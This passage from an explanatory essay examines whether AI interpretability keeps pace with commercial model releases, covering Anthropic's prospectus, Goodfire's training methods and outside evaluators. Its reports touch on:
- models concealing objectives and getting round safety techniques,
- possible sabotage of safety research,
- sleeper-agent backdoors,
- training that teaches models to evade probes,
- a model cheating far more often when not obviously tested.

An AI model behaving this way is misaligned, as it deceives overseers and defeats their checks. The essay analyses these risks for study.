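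Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different kinds of coverage, so they don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata counts neuron poles whose main job a person can name, while Hilton is talking about the workings of the whole model. Researchers could identify almost all of a model's parts and still understand very little of what they do together.

In an informal note, Olah compares a neural network to a compiled computer program, which a computer can run but people find very hard to read. In this comparison, a neuron or feature corresponds to a variable, a place where the program stores a value. Labelling all the neurons would be like learning what each variable in a bank's software holds, such as the balance or the interest rate. That would help a programmer, who would still have to find out when the program adds interest, how it rounds the result, and what it does with a negative balance.

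Much of the equivalent information in a language model lies in the connections between neurons, which can be misleading even when both ends have clear labels. In the earlier toy case, "bridge" was (1, 1, 0) and "red" was (1, 0, 1). A neuron that detects "red" by multiplying the stream by (1, 0, 1) gets 2 from "red" but also 1 from "bridge". Someone reading the weights would see a connection from "bridge" to this neuron and might think the model used it. But if bridges never appear in the texts where the neuron matters, the connection is only a side effect of the overlap between the two vectors.

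Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer small enough for them to examine each connection's effect. Removing interference weights could leave a much simpler network to explain, but only if researchers can reliably recognise them.

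Like the features in Anthropic's first graphs, neuron labels don't explain attention. They are also too imprecise for many calculations. Even with good labels and a diagram of the connections, Anthropic's researchers could not predict exactly what Claude's addition circuit would output with part of it suppressed.

Researchers also lack an agreed way to divide a network into units larger than neurons. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that nobody has a clear enough account of what a circuit is, and that the real source of confusion is details that look like technicalities, such as where one circuit ends and another begins. Two people with the same perfect labels could therefore still disagree about how many mechanisms a model has.

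A fair test of the labels would be how well they predict unfamiliar behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire articles, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the researchers used and proposes harder ones, including jailbreaks, nonsense, odd strings that make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules a model can learn only from the prompt. The reply also suggests that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would. A neuron labelled "Colorado" might not help at all with a prompt about Denver, but a neuron that fires on harmful requests could reveal something about a harmless-looking jailbreak that the prompt does not.

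## Whether understanding comes second to commercial goals

Reading neurons and tracing circuits takes skilled researchers a long time, and the AI companies that employ many of them make their money from new models. In his April 2025 essay admitting how little the industry understands its models, Amodei said that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, with the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. The three companies' actions since then give some idea of how they weigh this research against commercial goals.

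### The 2027 target

In the same essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. The 2027 goal seems to be based more on when he thought people would need the tools than on when he expected the tools to be ready.

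It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal. Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so the share that a method detects can't be calculated. The closest substitute is to plant a problem in a model and test whether the method finds it. With Anthropic's activation verbalizer but no training data, AI auditors found one planted aim in at most 15% of attempts. Their success rate would have to more than triple for them to find even this one problem most of the time, and "reliably" suggests a higher standard than that. The deadline is the end of 2027 at the latest, and Anthropic will probably miss it unless its methods improve a great deal. They could improve faster than in the past because Anthropic's models now do some of its safety research.

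### Teams, money and releases

All three companies still work on interpretability. OpenAI found the toxic persona feature, Google DeepMind turned to more practical aims, and Anthropic has done the most to use this research in its safety checks.

Their spending is harder to compare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. That could mean a tenth or a half, and interpretability is only one part of this work. The blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its May 2026 funding round would support safety and interpretability.

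Spending on interpretability and on computing can still be compared very roughly. *The Story So Far*, a light-hearted essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts interpretability spending during the field's most hopeful years at tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic's computing commitments total about $750 billion (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Even $100 million would be less than 1/7,000 of that. The two figures cover different years, and some of the computing will go to safety research, so the real ratio could be very different. But the ratio would have to be off by a factor of hundreds for interpretability to look like a major expense.

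Between February and November 2026, Anthropic released at least eight versions of Claude: Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. This count excludes Mythos Preview, which went only to selected organisations.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its sale of shares on 26 October 2026, with an unusually long list of risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. American companies have to tell investors what could go wrong and may face lawsuits if they leave out a risk, so a long list isn't in itself a sign of unusual honesty.

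Some of the warnings concern how well Anthropic can understand its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result". In 2025 Amodei had described a race in which interpretability kept advancing but might advance too slowly. In the prospectus, Anthropic raises the worse possibility that it could come to understand its models less well than it does now.

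The company also warned that it could lose track of its own operations, because its models do a growing share of its coding and research. A misaligned model could undermine the safety research it was helping with, or plant weaknesses in the training of its successors. According to Mills, Anthropic added that models could do more work on their own than human reviewers can monitor.

The prospectus also describes a conflict with commercial goals. Anthropic's success depends largely on having the best models, and the company acknowledged that the models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

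Journalists treated all this as startlingly candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company, and also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He adds that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, investors are funding the kind of progress that Amodei says could outpace understanding.

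Shareholders will have limited power to push Anthropic in either direction. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they will largely decide. They will still face commercial pressure. Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and at that rate, covering $750 billion of computing would take about 11 years of revenue.

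### Releasing models faster than anyone can explain them

Nobody at Anthropic seriously disputes that the company builds models it cannot fully explain. Amodei said in 2025 that this was true of the whole industry. People disagree about whether a company should release such a model.

Amodei replies that one company's restraint would achieve little, because less careful developers would carry on. In 2025 he wanted instead to speed up interpretability research and restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He argued that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems.

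By September 2026 he had concluded that speeding up the science would not be enough, and he wanted companies to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he warned that this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive anyone and studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, can teach researchers a great deal about what can go wrong, so they could make good use of an extra year or two.

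Anthropic has offered to do much less on its own. In November, in a sequel to the essay, Amodei announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about this. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

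Two weeks is short compared with the time explanations take. At two hours a prompt, one researcher could trace circuits for about 40 prompts in ten working days. Amodei called the promise a small first step, and its purpose is to slow AI's improvement of itself rather than to give interpretability researchers a deadline. The promise also concerns research, so it doesn't require Anthropic to delay selling a model until someone has explained it.

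Anthropic once seemed likely to make such a link. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to sort models into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements at each higher level. In 2025 Amodei expected that a "brain scan" for lying, power-seeking and other problems would probably become a key part of testing level 4 models and deciding how to deploy them. But the company has since abandoned the levels, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It now requires a strong argument that a model is safe, and it admits that this leaves room for judgement. Mowshowitz writes that, for outsiders, the point of the levels was to force Anthropic to keep a promise even when that became expensive.

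Anthropic does audit each major model more thoroughly than any rule requires, and has published much unflattering evidence in the process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Holding back Mythos Preview fits that description, but Anthropic did so because of the model's hacking ability, not because it could not explain the model. The charge that Anthropic puts commercial goals ahead of understanding therefore seems justified, even if the same is true of its competitors.

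### Explanation as publicity

Haley Moller makes a different complaint in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*. In 2026 Anthropic published a post about "emotion concepts" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, patterns associated with states such as fear and desperation that affect what the model does. The page had a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller objects that the company was explaining its product and advertising it in the same place, and that nobody in the industry found this odd.

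She doesn't accuse anyone of inventing results, and accepts that the research may be scientifically meaningful. She thinks the bias comes in through emphasis, tone and the choice of questions. Almost every major finding, she writes, comes with two claims. The first is that a certain pattern affects the model's behaviour. Evidence for that does not support the second claim, which is that the model can therefore be understood and controlled, and that the people who found the pattern are the ones to trust with it.

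Even an admission of ignorance can serve a company's commercial goals. When Anthropic says that nobody understands language models, it describes a real gap in knowledge and also presents itself as one of the few organisations able to fill it. Moller sees the same pattern in a series of Anthropic studies on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that survive safety training. The company first showed that such behaviours could exist, and later published probes to detect them. She grants that an honest research programme with no interest in publicity would develop in the same way, which makes the charge difficult to test.

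Better evidence is that companies often publish results that make them look bad and would not help sell a model. Anthropic was open about how often circuit tracing fails and how often its verbalizer invents details, and Google DeepMind reported that a simple probe outperformed its autoencoders.

But the summaries written for the general public are less careful. Anthropic's summary of the J-space research plays down how much Claude needs the J-space to recall facts, and its summary on persona vectors gives no figure for their accuracy. These problems are small, but they are where Moller's argument would lead one to expect them, because far more people read the summaries than the papers.

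A reader also can't tell what a company has left out. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, says this sentence supports a distinction she has long made between how many pages a company publishes and how complete they are.

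Moller ends by inviting readers to subscribe to *Interpreted*, her new publication about who gets to explain AI, which she describes as free of commercial pressure to make any company look trustworthy. By her own standard, her page also combines explanation with selling. The invitation and Anthropic's "Try Claude" button are both reasons to check the evidence, but they don't make her argument or Anthropic's findings wrong.

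### Interpretability as a product

Anthropic's founders made interpretability a central part of the company in 2021, about two years before they released Claude to the public. By 2025 Amodei also planned to make money from it. He said Anthropic would try to use it to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations. Mortgage lenders, for example, can't use opaque models because the law requires them to be able to explain their decisions. Amodei told competitors who disliked Anthropic having this advantage to invest more in interpretability themselves.

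Goodfire, where Cammarata did his research on neurons, is built on this idea. Moller describes such firms as selling a way of seeing a model rather than the model itself. Goodfire wants to go further, and its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out a plan to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example.

Its illustration is a text in which someone does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gives each feature from a sparse autoencoder a score, the average over the tokens of

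a(f · g),

where *a* is the feature's activation at a token, *f* is its pattern, and *g* is the gradient there, which gives the direction of change that the example calls for. Take an invented case with two tokens, in which the maths feature is (1, 0) and the pirate feature is (0, 1):

| | Gradient | Maths activation | Pirate activation | Maths score | Pirate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
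| Token 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | | | | 1.5 | 3 |

By this measure, the example affects pirate talk twice as strongly as maths. A developer could then choose to keep only the maths. Deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way, but Goodfire says that other algorithms succeed. It suggests that a language model with a written set of principles could eventually review every example and select what the model in training should learn from it.

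Any developer would benefit from better control over training, which might also prevent something like emergent misalignment. The main objection is that this control could ruin interpretability as a check. If developers train a model until a probe stops finding deception, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the probe misses. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect on written reasoning.

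Goodfire takes the objection seriously and has some evidence against its simplest version. To make a model invent fewer facts, it used a probe to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training could therefore change the activations the probe read only by writing different text. Goodfire reports that made-up claims decreased, that the method held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. These results are encouraging, but researchers can check a made-up fact against the world and have no similar way to check for a hidden aim, so a failure there could go unnoticed.

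For the more general problem, Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability methods and testing with another. This would help only if the methods fail in different ways. Two tools that read the same activations may well miss the same things, as a sparse autoencoder and a probe would if the model stored something in a form neither can detect. Goodfire could find out by planting a problem in a model, training against it with one method, and checking whether the other still correctly shows whether the problem is present. Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos Preview and did not use the model's features as a training signal.

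There is also a scientific argument for commercial use. Researchers have struggled to agree on how to measure progress in interpretability. Goodfire's criterion is whether the tools make training produce the result someone wanted, which is a demanding form of the intervention test. Customers who pay for that result also pay for the research behind it. Goodfire's studies of neurons, which any researcher can now use or dispute, show that a commercial company can fund basic science.

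However, the money will tend to go towards problems that customers notice. A bank will pay for a model that makes up fewer facts, but it has much less reason to pay for evidence that a model has no hidden aim, because everyone would share the benefit and the bank would see no difference from day to day. The commercial argument is therefore convincing for interpretability in general but weak for the audits that Amodei's 2027 goal was about.

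### Who is allowed to look

Outsiders cannot repeat most of Anthropic's experiments on Claude because they don't have its weights. Moller cites a 2023 report by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager on outside researchers' access to advanced models, and concludes that limited access both slows their work and changes what they study. They give up questions that require examining a model's internals and test its behavior instead, which leaves the companies as the only authorities on how their own models work.

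Openly available models make this less serious than it sounds. Researchers elsewhere have tried circuit tracing, the Jacobian lens and the rhyming experiments on such models, and in some cases they disagreed with Anthropic. This lets them check whether a method works in general, but not whether Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview, and mistakes would matter most for the strongest models. Even METR, which had more access than most, could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

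In 2026 two companies began giving outside evaluators access. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have this access, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

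OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements improve on reading a system card because an evaluator who can see internal records is much better placed to notice what a company has left out, the weakness Amodei conceded. But access depends on the company's consent, and an agreed scope can exclude the most awkward question. Six people can also repeat only a fraction of what Anthropic's own researchers do. Amodei described their job as verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models and of the training process. This is closer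 to supervision than to replication. A METR employee could confirm that Anthropic ran an audit the way it said it did without knowing whether the verbalizer's descriptions were true.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI could change this, since Goodfire specializes in examining the inside of models. It also has a commercial interest in showing that such work is worthwhile, so its reports will need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

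### Judging models by what they do

All four complaints assume that understanding a model's internals matters for deciding whether to release it. The researcher Sayash Kapoor holds that people can judge and regulate AI systems by how they perform, without fully understanding how they work inside. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work and identified their side effects.

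Amodei is closer to this view than his warnings suggest. In 2025 he opposed any law that would make companies examine their models' internals, because the methods were so immature that it was "not even clear" what such a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose how they test their models, including how they use interpretability. In November 2026 he proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A government could enforce most of these while knowing very little about features or circuits.

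For many uses, Kapoor's position is hard to fault. If a model summarises medical notes, a hospital can measure the error rate by comparing a sample of the summaries with the originals. Knowing which neurons were active would add little. Dealing with the goblins did not require an explanation of the model's internals either.

The comparison with drugs fails when a system can recognise that it is being tested, because a pill can't behave better during a clinical trial. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated in 34% of peralice's ordinary runs but in only 7% of those that mentioned a benchmark. If a regulator allowed models to cheat at most 10% of the time on such tasks, Fable 5.2 would pass when it was obviously being tested and fail otherwise.

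Kapoor's approach can deal with part of this. Comparing two prompts was enough to find the gap between 34% and 7%, without access to Fable's activations. Regulators could require tests that look like ordinary work and monitoring of what models do for real customers. Both would measure performance without relying on tests that are obviously tests.

Realistic tests and monitoring would work less well for harm that is rare or irreversible. Monitoring detects a problem only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a bad summary but not for a serious cyberattack. Realistic tests also become harder to write as models get better at recognising them, and a model may recognise a test without saying so. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to read the model's activations to detect most of this recognition, and change those activations to test how the recognition affected the model's behaviour.

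Performance is a reasonable basis for most regulation today, and requiring a full explanation before release would amount to banning language models. But if a model may be behaving well because it has detected that it is being tested, a regulator would want some evidence about its internal workings, even from tools that are often wrong. At present, that evidence comes mainly from the company that wants to sell the model.
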